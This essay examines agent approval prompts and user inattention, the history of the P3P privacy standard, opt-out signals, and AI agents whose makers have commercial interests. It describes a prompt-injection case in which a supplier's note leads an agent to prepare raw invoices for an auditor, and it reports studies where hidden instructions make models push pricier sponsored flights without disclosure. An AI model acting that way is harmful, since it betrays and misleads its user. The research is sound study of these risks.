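Reading a prompt carefully helps little if the prompt leaves out what matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files (2026)* gives the example of approving `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but lets the agent run whatever the file contains. The study examined 290 reports and found that users had switched approvals off in 80 of them and faced uninformative prompts in 31. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem (2026)*, a bare command on a single line is the most common kind of prompt and the least informative.

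Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured how much the content of an approval prompt matters. In one of their examples, a user wants an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that it breaks the user's instruction.

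Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four designs. With a short description of the action, they approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the action reduced this to 43%, and adding the user's original instructions and a full log reduced it to 33%. The fourth design presented the same facts as the third but stated their combined effect in a sentence, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. Approvals fell to 24%, though the difference from the third design could be due to chance.

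The better prompts took about twice as long to answer, with a median of 33 seconds for the fourth design and 16 for the short description. Participants also became a little more likely to refuse legitimate requests. Half the requests were unsafe, so participants had good reason to stay alert. Someone who sees one unsafe request in a thousand might not read the sentence at all.

### What inattention does to the calculation

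The rule for when to ask can take inattention into account. Let m be the chance that a user approves an unwanted action when the agent asks about it. As before, a wanted action is worth 1, an unwanted one costs L, a question costs c, and p is the probability that the user wants the action. The expected value of asking changes from p − c to

p − (1 − p)mL − c

Asking is now better than doing nothing when p > (c + mL)/(1 + mL), and better than acting when p < 1 − c/((1 − m)L). For the non-refundable €200 ticket, L was 20 and c was 0.05. The table shows the effect of different values of m.

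| Where m comes from | m | Asking beats doing nothing if p is above | Acting beats asking if p is above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A user who reads everything | 0 | 0.05 | 0.9975 |
| Hossain and colleagues, effect spelled out | 0.242 | 0.837 | 0.997 |
| Yan, approval of every action | 0.403 | 0.895 | 0.996 |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 0.55 | 0.921 | 0.994 |
| Anthropic, all testers | 0.864 | 0.948 | 0.982 |
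| Anthropic, after 50 or more prompts | 0.95 | 0.9525 | 0.95 |

If the user is attentive, asking about a ticket can be useful even when the agent thinks the user probably doesn't want it. If the user is as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, asking beats doing nothing only when the agent is already about 95% sure the user wants the ticket, because asking such a user is nearly the same as going ahead. In the last row, asking is not the best choice at any value of p.

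This is an illustration, not an estimate of how people buy tickets. Someone about to spend €200 of their own money may check more carefully than a paid tester reviewing a command. The formula assumes users approve everything they want, which Hossain and colleagues' participants didn't always do, and it leaves out Horvitz's option of "doing less".

The rule treats each question separately, so it leaves out approval fatigue. If questions tire people, every question about something trivial raises m for the important ones that follow. An agent that asks about everything may therefore protect its user less than one that asks only about purchases and deletions. Users may also turn the questions off. In a small study reported in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 people said they chose "Always Allow" just to get rid of the prompts.

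### Is an unread approval consent?

Under the criteria for informed consent that the Mozilla team applied to cookies, an unread approval is agreement without comprehension. If the prompt shows only a line of code, most people haven't received proper disclosure either. The click still shows that the user was happy for the agent to get on with the job. That is reasonable evidence that they accepted ordinary steps towards it, such as running a program's tests, but poor evidence that they accepted the deletion of a database.

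Whether the user is to blame for approving something harmful depends on what they could reasonably have noticed. Suppose Rosa's agent asks her one question a month, and she approves "Pay €200 for a ticket you can't refund?" without reading it. She has been careless. A person who approves `python3 setup.py` and loses their files has a much better excuse, because they couldn't have predicted that from reading the prompt.

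It is harder to judge someone who has already answered 50 prompts and misses a command they would normally have understood. If about 95 people in 100 would have done the same, it seems unfair to say that this person fell short of a reasonable standard. We do blame a driver who hits a cyclist while looking at their phone, even though many drivers look at theirs, because the driver could have put the phone away. It is very difficult to read the fifty-first prompt as carefully as the first. But the user can notice that they have stopped reading, and then take away the agent's access to anything valuable or make a backup. If they are at fault, it is for failing to do that. Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who gave their agents more autonomy added more safeguards to compensate.

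If the company that makes an agent knows that users approve 97% of requests and that testers missed most of the dangerous ones, it can't fairly cite a click as proof that the user accepted the risk. The user's approval also doesn't count as consent from third parties. If the agent sends a customer's records to a stranger, the customer never approved it.

### When software approves instead

With an automatic reviewer, users no longer approve each action. They agree to let a model decide which actions may go ahead. This single decision is easier to take seriously than the hundredth prompt of the day, as long as users know they are making it. Anthropic switched the reviewer on in new sessions for users who had never chosen a setting, and told them in a notice. Some users who had chosen a different setting got a prompt asking whether to switch. Early browsers accepted cookies without telling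 users, so a notice is an improvement, but people may not read notices either, and anyone who missed this one has not really agreed to the reviewer.

A reviewer may also check for something other than what the user cares about. A model that looks for danger would not flag a flight with a tight connection, and only Rosa knows that she would rather pay more for a direct one. So the agent still needs to ask about preferences, even if software handles safety. In a version of this arrangement in Yan's study, a model allowed eight actions, all of which the task required, and referred the other ten to the user, including all seven that went beyond the task. This cut the number of prompts from 18 to 10, but participants approved 46% of the seven extra actions, slightly more than when they had to decide on everything.

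If the reviewer mistakenly allows a command that destroys a user's files, responsibility shifts toward the maker, because the user never approved that command, even carelessly. The maker built the reviewer, measured how often it failed and recommended it over the user's own judgement, so it would be strange to blame the user for relying on it. The user is still responsible for the task they set, the access they gave the agent, and ignoring a clear instruction about when not to rely on the reviewer.

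Anthropic sensibly advises users to review high-stakes changes by hand, but its own testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session, so users who follow the advice may be less well protected than they think. For better protection, they would need a prompt that spells out the effect of the change and a safeguard that doesn't depend on their attention, such as a backup. Many users seem to want this kind of protection. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, more than half of the answers called for firm limits, visible actions or a way to undo mistakes.

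## Can software accept privacy terms for its user?

People who stop reading prompts might do better to state their wishes once and let software apply them. Engineers tried this with websites' privacy policies long before language models could carry out tasks. Hardly anyone reads those policies, and for good reason. In *Necessary But Not Sufficient*, the computer scientist Lorrie Faith Cranor (2013) cites an estimate that reading each visited site's policy once a year would take a person 244 hours.

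The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, took up the problem in 1997 with its Platform for Privacy Preferences, or P3P. A website would describe what it did with visitors' data in a form that programs could read. Users would tell their browsers which practices they found acceptable, and the browsers would check each site's description against those preferences. Cranor's later account of the standard's failure is more convincing because she chaired the group that wrote it and had reason to defend it.

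### The plan to negotiate

P3P grew out of a system for labelling web pages, which people used mostly to judge whether a page was suitable for children. Cranor (2002), in *The Role of Privacy Advocates and Data Protection Authorities in the Design*, recalls that Paul Resnick, one of the system's leaders, suggested at a 1996 meeting that labels could also describe how sites handled personal information. He also wanted people to be able to negotiate with sites about it. Some privacy advocates at the meeting warned that the idea would need laws and enforcement behind it.

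DesAutels, Lucas and Reagle (1998), in *P3P Protocol and Data Transport Working Group Draft White Paper*, designed the negotiation with thirteen kinds of message. In one example, a site asks to give the visitor an identifier so that it can recognise them anonymously on later visits. The browser refuses and offers to accept an identifier for the current visit only. The site agrees and the page appears. The user, who only typed an address, may never learn that the browser negotiated.

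A site could also offer a discount or bonus in return for data the user would normally withhold. If the two sides couldn't agree, either could end the exchange, and the site could show a fallback page. Even when a site's practices suited the user from the start, the browser and the site had to exchange a proposal so that an agreement covered the visit. Later versions would have added digital signatures to make it hard for either side to deny what it had agreed. The browser's maker decided whether the browser would ask the user before agreeing.

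The original P3P would therefore have accepted privacy terms for its user in a fairly strong sense. W3C gave this up in stages. Cranor describes how it replaced repeated offers and counter-offers with a single round, in which the site had to make all its offers at once and the browser picked one, and then removed negotiation altogether. Sites would have needed special software to negotiate, and industry showed little interest. DesAutels and colleagues had themselves expected most sites to make "take it or leave it" offers.

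A theoretical analysis by Cranor and Resnick also concluded that negotiation would probably encourage sites to adopt strategies that did nothing for their visitors' privacy. Suppose 100 people visit the site in the example. Eighty have browsers that will accept a lasting identifier, and 20 have browsers that will accept one only for the current visit. If the site starts by asking for a short-lived identifier, it gets 100 of them. If it starts by asking for a lasting one and settles for a short-lived one when a browser refuses, it gets 80 lasting identifiers and 20 short-lived ones. The site loses nothing by asking for more first, and 80 people end up with less privacy than it would have given them. Many of the 80 would probably be people who had never changed their browser's settings.

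The group also dropped a feature that would have sent users' details to a site automatically if its terms suited them. Some members had never liked having a privacy tool that also made it easier to hand over data. In January 1998 the European Commission had raised concerns that such software might transfer data without consent, and about who would choose the default settings. Removing the feature partly addressed the concern about consent, but the choice of default settings turned out to matter a great deal.

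### How the matching worked

W3C (2002) issued the finished standard on 16 April 2002. A site that adopted it translated its privacy policy into XML, a text format that programs can read, and listed which policy covered which pages in a file at a standard address. The browser fetched the policy and compared it with the user's preferences. If the two didn't match, the browser responded in whatever way its makers had chosen, such as showing a warning or refusing a cookie.

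A P3P policy consisted mostly of multiple-choice answers. For each set of data, the site chose from 17 data categories, 12 purposes, six kinds of recipient and five rules about how long it would keep the data. It could mark some uses as opt-in or opt-out. Sites listed only what they did, so leaving out a practice amounted to denying it.

*The Platform for Privacy Preferences 1.0 (P3P1.0) Specification* (Cranor, Langheinrich and colleagues, 2000), a late draft of the standard, required browsers to be able to import privacy preferences and compare them with sites' policies. People who didn't want to write their own rules could have borrowed a set from an organisation they trusted. Cranor and colleagues acknowledged that P3P had no technical means of making sites do what they promised.

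An example from Cranor, Dobbs and colleagues (2006), in *The Platform for Privacy Preferences 1.1 (P3P1.1) Specification*, shows what the comparison involves. Claudia visits an online shop. Its home page collects only the usual log of visits. Its checkout page asks for her name, address, credit card number and telephone number, to be used only for completing her order. Claudia might have given her browser either of two rules:

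- **Broad rule:** warn me whenever a site asks for my telephone number.
- **Narrow rule:** warn me only if the site asks for my telephone number and will give it to others or use it for anything beyond the current order.

To apply the narrow rule, the browser needs three lists from the policy: the data the site collects (D), the purposes (U) and the recipients (R). It warns Claudia if her telephone number is in D and either U contains something other than the current order or R contains someone other than the shop. The last row of the table uses a fuller sample policy from the same document, in which the shop also wants the number to contact the customer.

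| Page | What the shop does with the number | Broad rule | Narrow rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Home page | Doesn't ask for it | No warning | No warning |
| Checkout, simple policy | Completes the order | Warning | No warning |
| Checkout, fuller policy | Also contacts the customer | Warning | Warning |

With the narrow rule and the simple policy, Claudia buys her goods without seeing any message. She seems to have accepted the shop's terms, although she hasn't read them, because she chose a rule she could understand and her browser applied it correctly. If the shop then sells her number, it has done something she never accepted, and her choice of rule doesn't excuse the shop.

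Rules like these soon need exceptions, though. In the fuller policy, the shop's marketing partners may also telephone customers, but only those who tick a box. Claudia may not mind a site that asks first, but her narrow rule doesn't allow for permission. She would have to add an exception for it, and then perhaps another for delivery firms. P3P could describe many such distinctions, but someone still had to decide which ones mattered to her.

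### Internet Explorer's shortcut

Microsoft's Internet Explorer 6, released in 2001, was the first major browser to use P3P. Besides full policies, the standard allowed a "compact policy", a string of short codes that a site could send with a cookie so that the browser could judge the cookie quickly. TEL, for example, meant that the site would use the data for telemarketing, and PHY meant that it collected details such as postal addresses or telephone numbers. A lowercase "i" or "o" after a purpose code meant that the visitor could opt in or opt out.

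*Token Attempt*, by Leon, Cranor and colleagues (2010), explains how Internet Explorer used these codes at its default setting. The browser rejected third-party cookies that had no compact policy, or whose codes showed that the company collected identifying information without giving people a choice. If a cookie with such codes came from the site the user was visiting, the browser kept it only for that session.

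Internet Explorer accepted and refused privacy terms on behalf of millions of people, but it mostly applied Microsoft's default settings, which the vast majority of users never changed. The browser's menus and settings did not mention P3P by name, and when it blocked a cookie it displayed a small picture of an eye with a no-entry sign. Cranor asked hundreds of people at her talks about both, and apart from privacy experts, almost nobody had heard of P3P or knew what the picture meant. Her audiences weren't a proper sample, but they were probably more interested in the subject than most people.

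Microsoft's default settings protected people who knew nothing about them, which the browsers that Friedman's team examined in 1999 had not done. In both cases, though, leaving the settings alone didn't amount to consent. At most, Microsoft's users had accepted the company's judgement, and hardly any of them knew that it was exercising it.

Compact policies also put some honest companies at a disadvantage. Suppose a site shares its visitors' film preferences anonymously but keeps their addresses to itself. A full policy could cover these practices in two separate statements, but a compact policy combined them in one string, so the site appeared to share the addresses too. A company that described its practices accurately could therefore have its cookies blocked, while one that left out a few codes could have them accepted. Version 1.1 included a proposed fix, but W3C never completed that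 version and Microsoft did not adopt the change.

### Why few sites joined in

Many large websites adopted P3P early. In April 2002, Cranor counted it on six of the ten most popular websites and 30% of the top hundred, according to InternetNews' *Finally, Agreement on P3P*. The share among popular sites stayed at about a third. Adoption was much lower elsewhere. A 2003 survey cited by Leon and colleagues found P3P on roughly 10% of 5,739 websites.

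Cranor thinks P3P was not more widely adopted mainly because companies had little to gain from it. Politicians and regulators had pressed the industry to address privacy in the late 1990s, but the pressure had eased by the time the standard came out. Netscape 7 supported P3P, but Firefox, Safari and Chrome never did. A site usually lost nothing by ignoring the standard unless it depended on third-party cookies reaching Internet Explorer users. Advertising networks did, so many of them adopted P3P.

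Writing an accurate policy was also difficult. While the group was drafting the standard, some members argued that consumers only wanted to know whether a site shared their data. Companies wanted to distinguish between sharing with subsidiaries, business partners, firms with similar practices and so on. Cranor once counted about three dozen proposed kinds of recipient. The group settled on six, and in her later work on software for users she never needed to show more than three.

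Website owners misunderstood some of the answers. Commercial sites often selected the purpose "historical", which was meant for government agencies that must keep records by law. Leon and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 73% of 14,720 full policies contained syntax errors. The same researchers compared P3P policies with the ordinary written ones at 21 popular sites and found conflicts at every one. Companies complained both that P3P was too complicated and that it couldn't express what they did. Some also objected that it exposed the "gory detail" of their practices, but P3P was meant to inform people about those practices.

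Programmers made mistakes as well. When Internet Explorer turned a policy into an English report, it left out any data that the site had listed by name instead of by category. A user who read the report could therefore be misled even if the site's policy was accurate.

Work on an improved version ended in November 2006, when W3C (2006) reported "insufficient momentum" among the people who would have had to build it.

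### What happened when sites lied

Before the P3P standard was final, Ben Wright suggested that websites send codes that would satisfy Internet Explorer, plus an extra one that in effect meant "just kidding". Cranor (2002) replied on a public mailing list that this clearly broke the P3P rules. Unknown codes did not change the meaning of the others, so the site would still be making a statement about its privacy practices. Many people also thought US regulators would regard the trick as deceptive.

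Leon and colleagues measured how common such behaviour had become by 2010. They collected compact policies from 33,139 websites and wrote programs to check for invalid codes, missing required codes and codes that contradicted one another. They found errors at 11,176 of the sites, or 34%. Internet Explorer's default filter would have accepted 98% of the faulty policies.

The filter looked only for combinations of codes that Microsoft considered unsatisfactory. It ignored codes it didn't recognise and did not check that the required ones were there. Amazon's entire compact policy was the made-up code "AMZN", and Facebook's was at one point "HONK". In P3P, leaving out a practice amounts to denying it, so a company that sent only "HONK" was in effect telling the browser that it collected nothing.

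Some of the errors were innocent. People swapped letters within codes or added an "a" where the rules didn't allow one, and Leon and colleagues left the most common harmless slip out of their total. A few hosting companies also accounted for many of the faulty sites, and counting each internet domain once lowers the error rate to 24%. However, the programs could only catch errors visible in the policy itself, so they couldn't detect false statements written in valid codes.

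The copying is the best evidence that many sites were not trying to describe their own practices. The same faulty string, "CAO PSA OUR", appeared 2,756 times. Leon and colleagues traced it to a Microsoft support page, which recommended it to web developers whose cookies Internet Explorer was blocking. Another string, which had no formal errors, appeared 4,360 times and came from a blog post that promised it would get cookies past any privacy setting. Leon and colleagues checked 30 of the sites that used it. They found no written privacy policy on 15 of them, and none of the other 15 had one that properly matched the codes.

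Whether people had kept their browser's default setting or carefully chosen a stricter one, they were relying on statements that the browser couldn't check. They could not reasonably have known that a company was lying, and it would be unfair to hold them responsible for cookies the browser accepted as a result.

Regulators from several countries agreed in 2002 that consumers could rely on a P3P policy as a statement by the company, so a company could face legal action over a false one. But Cranor found that no regulator had publicly taken action over P3P by June 2012. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices, didn't check P3P policies, and 134 of the sites it had certified had faulty compact policies. Customers sued Amazon in 2011. A judge dismissed the case that December, largely because they hadn't alleged any harm, but allowed one claim in a revised version to go ahead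 in June 2012.

The matter reached the newspapers in February 2012. Researchers had revealed that Google was bypassing cookie blocking in Apple's Safari browser, and Microsoft then accused it of doing much the same to Internet Explorer. Instead of P3P codes, Google had put an English sentence saying this was not a P3P policy. Google replied that Microsoft's system was out of date and that more than 11,000 other sites also had invalid policies, as the Carnegie Mellon study had found.

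Google's defence is stronger against Microsoft than against Google's own users. Microsoft had built a filter that anyone could fool and had published a string that would fool it. But Internet Explorer's users had done nothing wrong, and other companies' dishonesty was no reason to ignore the users' settings. The sentence was honest, but it was sent only to a program that couldn't understand it. Later that year Google agreed to pay $22.5 million to settle US government charges that it had misled Safari users. Those charges concerned what Google had told people in ordinary English and did not involve P3P.

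W3C marked version 1.1 as retired on 30 August 2018. W3C's *P3P Specification Working Group* page now lists version 1.0 as retired too.

### Did people want the information?

Tests with better tools suggest that indifference to privacy was not the reason P3P failed. In 2002 AT&T released Privacy Bird, an add-on for Internet Explorer. It showed a green bird at sites that matched the user's preferences, a red one at sites that didn't, and a yellow one at sites with no P3P policy. The yellow bird was a sensible addition because it distinguished sites whose practices were unknown from sites that conflicted with the user's preferences.

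Cranor and her colleagues also built Privacy Finder, a search engine that rated each result on a five-point privacy scale, shown as a row of green and white boxes. They invited 89 people to a laboratory to try what they described as a new shopping search engine. The participants bought two items with their own credit cards, one likely to raise privacy concerns and one not. The researchers had arranged for the sites with the best privacy policies to charge the most.

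Most people bought from the cheapest sites when they saw no ratings, but when ratings were shown, a significant number paid extra to buy from a site with a better privacy policy, especially if the product was sensitive. The ratings influenced people most when they appeared in the search results, before people had visited a shop.

The shoppers were spending real money, which makes the result stronger than a survey in which people say they value privacy. But this was a laboratory study in which the researchers displayed the ratings prominently and arranged the prices, so it doesn't show that people would look for such ratings at home. It does suggest that the timing of information affects whether people act on it. Internet Explorer showed its picture of an eye after it had blocked something, when the user had nothing left to decide.

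### Was P3P an excuse to avoid legislation?

Some American privacy advocates opposed P3P from the start. The critic Jason Catlett wrote in 1999 that industry groups were using it "as an excuse to delay the progress of genuine enforceable privacy rights". The suspicion had some basis, because P3P grew out of a labelling system that industry had launched mainly as an alternative to laws on internet content. Critics also doubted that making policies easier to read would improve them much.

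P3P's supporters replied that they had never meant it to replace enforceable rights and that it could work alongside law. In August 2000, privacy commissioners from several German states and Zurich took a similar view, calling P3P useful but "not sufficient on its own" and asking for precise laws and effective monitoring as well.

The critics were right that P3P would not work without enforcement, and Cranor came to agree that such tools are not enough by themselves. It is harder to show that P3P delayed legislation. American regulators preferred to leave privacy largely to the market for most of the following decade, and they might have done so without P3P. *Many Failures*, the World Privacy Forum's history of privacy self-regulation, cites research on P3P alongside research on other voluntary schemes.

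Both sides may have underestimated how much the technology depended on the law. A browser can quickly check whether a site's privacy statement matches its user's preferences, but only somebody with the power to investigate the company can find out whether the statement is true. Without such investigators, the more closely a browser follows privacy statements, the more it benefits sites that make false ones.

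### Asking instead of reading

Under Do Not Track, the browser sent every site a short message that its user did not want to be tracked, whereas under P3P it read each site's description of its own privacy practices. Firefox and Internet Explorer both offered Do Not Track in 2011. The message was far simpler than a P3P policy and saved companies the work of writing one.

Do Not Track let a browser ask websites not to track its user, but nobody had settled what a company should do on receiving the request. A W3C group spent years trying to agree on what counted as tracking, and Cranor noted in 2012 that few websites acted on the request. That year Microsoft decided to turn Do Not Track on by default in Internet Explorer 10, and advertisers objected that a default chosen by Microsoft was not a user's choice. They had a point, but a default that allows tracking is not a user's choice either,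 and advertisers had not objected to that. W3C closed the group in 2019 without a working standard, and companies remained free to ignore the request. Robots.txt, the file in which website owners ask automated programs to stay away from certain pages, also depends on voluntary compliance.

Global Privacy Control, which a group of browser makers, publishers and researchers introduced in 2020, looks almost identical. The browser again sends a short message with each request, but this message has a definite legal meaning. California law gives people the right to tell a business not to sell their personal information or share it for advertising that follows them across sites, and businesses there must treat the signal as a use of that right. Colorado, Connecticut and several other states also require companies to honour such signals.

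In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million to settle a case brought by California's attorney general, who said, among other things, that the company had ignored the Global Privacy Control signal. No regulator had taken this first step toward enforcing P3P in a decade.

Colorado's rules also say that a tool already installed on a device can't have an opt-out signal on by default. If someone chooses to install a tool advertised as protecting privacy, however, that decision counts as their choice to opt out. This is a reasonable way to decide when software can act for its user. The person need not approve each message, or even know how it works, as long as they chose the tool to protect their privacy.

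Global Privacy Control covers much less than P3P tried to. Claudia can't use it to state her wish about her telephone number, and a site may go on collecting data for its own use. But it works because it is narrow. The user has only one thing to understand, and a regulator can test whether a company obeys by sending the signal and watching what the site does.

### California's browser law and the EU proposal

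A right that depends on a browser setting is of little use to people whose browser lacks that setting. Google's Chrome, the most widely used browser, did not include one, so users had to find an add-on. California's Opt Me Out Act, passed in October 2025, requires every browser to include an opt-out setting that is easy to find and use, starting on 1 January 2027. The law also protects browser makers from liability when a company ignores the opt-out signal.

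That division of duties fits the facts better than anything in the P3P standard. The browser maker provides the setting, the user makes a choice, and the company has to respect it, so each is responsible for something it can control. The user still has to turn the setting on, though, and most Internet Explorer users never changed theirs.

The European Commission went further in a November 2025 proposal, part of a package of changes to EU digital law. The proposal would let people give consent, as well as refuse it, through automatic signals that programs can read. Websites would have to accept these signals once technical standards exist, and makers of the main browsers would have to provide them. News media would be exempt, on the grounds that they depend on advertising.

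Consent by signal is a harder problem than refusal, because someone who accepts in advance may be agreeing to practices of companies they have never heard of. Refusing everything in advance loses the user some convenience, but they know roughly what they have decided. EU law requires consent to be specific and informed, so a single "yes to all" setting would be difficult to defend. A setting such as "yes to counting visitors, no to advertising" would be easier to defend, but it would require agreeing on categories that both companies and users understand, as P3P did.

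In a 2011 study by Cranor and her colleagues, 48 people in Pittsburgh had trouble with choices of this kind. Each installed and set up one of nine tools for limiting targeted advertising. Most wanted to block all or most of it and believed they had, but many were wrong. They also struggled to choose between advertising companies because they did not recognize most of the names.

### Leaving the choice to a language model

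A language model can read a privacy policy written for people, so an agent can check any site's terms even if the company hasn't translated them into a machine-readable format. This removes the main obstacle that limited P3P. The agent can also handle instructions that would have been tedious to write as rules, such as "my phone number is for the courier, nobody else".

A language model can't find out what a company has left out of its privacy policy. Leon and colleagues read 15 written policies from sites that used the copied P3P string, and five didn't mention cookies. A model also can't tell from a policy whether the company follows it. If the policy is false, a fluent summary of it may persuade users even more than the green bird icon that Privacy Bird displayed when a site's stated policy matched their preferences.

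The model also needs information about its user's preferences, and it isn't obvious where that should come from. It could learn from what the person accepted before, as Maes and Kozierok's calendar agent did. But people often approve things they don't want, as some of Yan's participants did with actions they had earlier ruled out. A model trained on those approvals would treat those actions as acceptable to them. The shoppers in Cranor's laboratory would also have seemed indifferent to privacy if judged only by what they bought without privacy ratings. What people say when they have been shown the consequences and had time to think is probably a better guide than what they clicked in a hurry.

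Negotiation over privacy terms may also return, because agents that can bargain over a bicycle can also bargain over data. Sites could then exploit the weakness that Cranor and Resnick identified by opening with their most demanding terms and giving way only to agents that refuse. In Anthropic's marketplace experiment, people with the weaker model got worse prices but were just as satisfied. A person whose agent gave away too much data would have even less evidence of a bad deal.

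Rosa's agent is booking her flight to Lisbon when the airline's site shows a cookie notice with a large button for accepting everything and a smaller link to other options. The agent presses the button because that is the quickest way to the timetable. Rosa asked for a flight and said nothing about tracking. By the Mozilla team's criteria, she hasn't consented, because nobody told her about the tracking and she had no chance to decline. She did give the agent access to the web, but it would be a stretch to say that she accepted whatever it might click on to save time.

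It would be different if she had set the agent to refuse optional tracking and to ask her when a site wouldn't let it continue without tracking. If it then told her that the airline would take €15 off the fare in return for sharing her travel history with hotels, and she agreed, she could fairly be held to that decision. If she had told the agent to take any discount worth more than €10, she would have less to complain about than someone who had left the default alone, though she might reasonably object if the history included her trips to a hospital. An agent that had read the airline's terms could have warned her about that before she set the rule, which is when the shoppers in the laboratory made the most use of what they were told.

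## Whom does an agent serve when its maker has interests too?

Rosa's agent can warn her about the airline's terms only if nothing in its design discourages the warning. Rosa gives the instructions, but the maker chose the default settings, how the agent ranks flights and what it refuses to do. The maker may also earn money from what she buys. If the airline pays the maker for each ticket, the maker would profit from an agent that didn't warn her, and Rosa would have no easy way to find out.

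This worry predates language models. Brown and Duguid, in *The Social Life of Information* (2000), recalled that Amazon used to recommend books much as the staff of a small bookshop might, until it emerged that publishers had paid for some of the endorsements. American Airlines' booking system was supposed to find every available flight but subtly favoured American's own. Amazon also promised to find customers the cheapest copy of an out-of-print book, but they complained that its program often recommended a more expensive one. Brown and Duguid asked whether such an agent was inept or corrupt, and whether its user could tell the difference.

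Someone who makes a single purchase usually can't tell whether a bad choice came from an inept agent or a corrupt one. An inept agent would probably make mistakes in all directions, while a corrupt agent's mistakes favour whoever is paying for influence. That pattern appears only when somebody compares many purchases.

### How a program can profit from steering its user

*An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users* (Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman, 2018) examines programs whose reward depends on what their users do, such as a video site's recommender that is rewarded when somebody clicks. The program learns from how users respond to its actions. In the paper's simplified model, it chooses the action with the highest expected utility, as Horvitz's LookOut does, but its designer decides how much each outcome is worth, and those values may not match what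 the user wants.

Suppose a travel program can suggest a €150 flight that earns its maker €2 or a nearly identical €220 flight that earns €8. Rosa would accept the first suggestion 90% of the time and the second 40% of the time. The maker would earn an average of €1.80 by suggesting the cheaper flight and €3.20 by suggesting the more expensive one, so a program that maximises its maker's earnings suggests the €220 flight. It would suggest the cheaper one only if Rosa's chance of accepting the €220 flight fell below 22.5%. Her power to refuse therefore limits how far the program can steer her. If an agent buys without asking, this limit disappears, and the €220 flight earns the maker more unless Rosa notices and stops using the agent.

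Burr and colleagues list four ways a program can influence people. It can offer them something they really want, exploit their mental shortcuts, deceive them (with a misleading headline, for example), or coerce them (for example, by making them watch an advertisement first). Offering people what they really want can suit everyone. Burr and colleagues also argue that the feedback these programs learn from can lead the programs to steer people away from what benefits them, so a maker may profit from steering that nobody planned.

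### Shadow principals

Agency law usually deals with a principal and an agent who acts for them. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, argues that this leaves out the companies that design, build and market AI agents. Lee calls them "shadow principals" because their influence is "persistent, extensive, obscured, though incomplete", even while the agent appears to work for its user. In Rosa's case, the maker can change the agent after she starts using it, and she can't read its hidden instructions, but her own instructions still have some effect.

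Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, had already used the term "shadow principal" for platforms and advertisers as well as developers. Rosa's agent could have several shadow principals, whose interests may conflict with one another as well as with hers.

Lee thinks that agency law cannot adequately deal with shadow principals and that they undermine its purpose, but would adapt the law's existing tools rather than abandon them. In *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) explain why the law doesn't already protect users. The law treats software as an instrument of the person using it, so the software can't owe anyone loyalty. Courts are also unlikely to treat the maker as the user's agent, because users don't directly control what the maker does.

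Treating the agent only as Rosa's instrument is unfair to users like her, because choices its maker shaped for the maker's own benefit then look like hers. A human travel agent who made choices for her with their own benefit in mind would owe her an explanation.

### Agents that favour the top of the page

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built an imitation online shop to find out what influences an agent's choices. Each page showed eight versions of a product, such as a stapler or a washing machine, in two rows of four. The researchers made 500 pages for each of eight kinds of product, shuffling positions and randomly varying prices, ratings and labels. Three AI models then chose a product to buy for a typical shopper.

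The researchers fitted a model to the results in which each product has a score, and the agent is more likely to choose products with higher scores. Being in the top row adds b to the score, and the price subtracts c × ln(price). A seller who moves from the bottom row to the top can therefore multiply the price by e^(b/c) and sell just as much. For Claude Sonnet 4, b was 1.224 and c was 1.623, so the factor was about 2.1, compared with about 1.9 for GPT-4.1 and 1.2 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference.

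Labels also affected the agents' choices. For a product an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time, a "Sponsored" label reduced the rate to 8–9%, while an "Overall Pick" label raised it to 20–43%. The agents favored products the shop endorsed, and the shop may have its own reasons for endorsing them.

These agents chose badly, but nobody had told them to favour any seller. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) describes how a platform can still profit from such a weakness. If sellers bid for the best positions, the highest bidders end up where agents tend to look first, even if the platform doesn't understand why this works so well.

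The shop was simpler than a real one, with no separate details page for each product. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may have different biases. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash during the research reversed its preference from the bottom row to the top, so even a user who had learned to allow for the bias could have been misled.

### When the company asks for a favour

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants. Hidden instructions asked the assistant to prioritise airlines that paid the company a commission, but left it free to recommend others. It had to choose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. Eighteen models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Models recommended it to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poorer. The rate was 83% for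 Grok 4.1 Fast and only 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus, but in a separate test Claude 4.5 Opus failed 98% of the time to disclose that a recommendation was sponsored.

The researchers wrote the commercial instructions themselves, so their results show what models may do when a company gives such instructions, but don't establish that any travel site has done so.

Users can sometimes protect themselves. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), a request of about thirty tokens (words or parts of words) removed the bias towards sponsored products in all twelve models tested, except when the sponsored product was harmful. This helps people who know to make the request, but it would be unfair to blame Rosa for failing to counter instructions she never saw.

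An agent can also favour a seller through the questions it asks. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, describes a choice between two pairs of headphones with the same battery life. The sponsored pair is more comfortable, and its rival is better on another quality. The agent asks only whether comfort or battery life matters more. A user who cares most about the quality the agent left out might truthfully answer "comfort". If so, a second program, which doesn't know who the sponsor is, recommends the sponsored pair. Li scores that pair at 0.525 for this user and its rival at 0.760.

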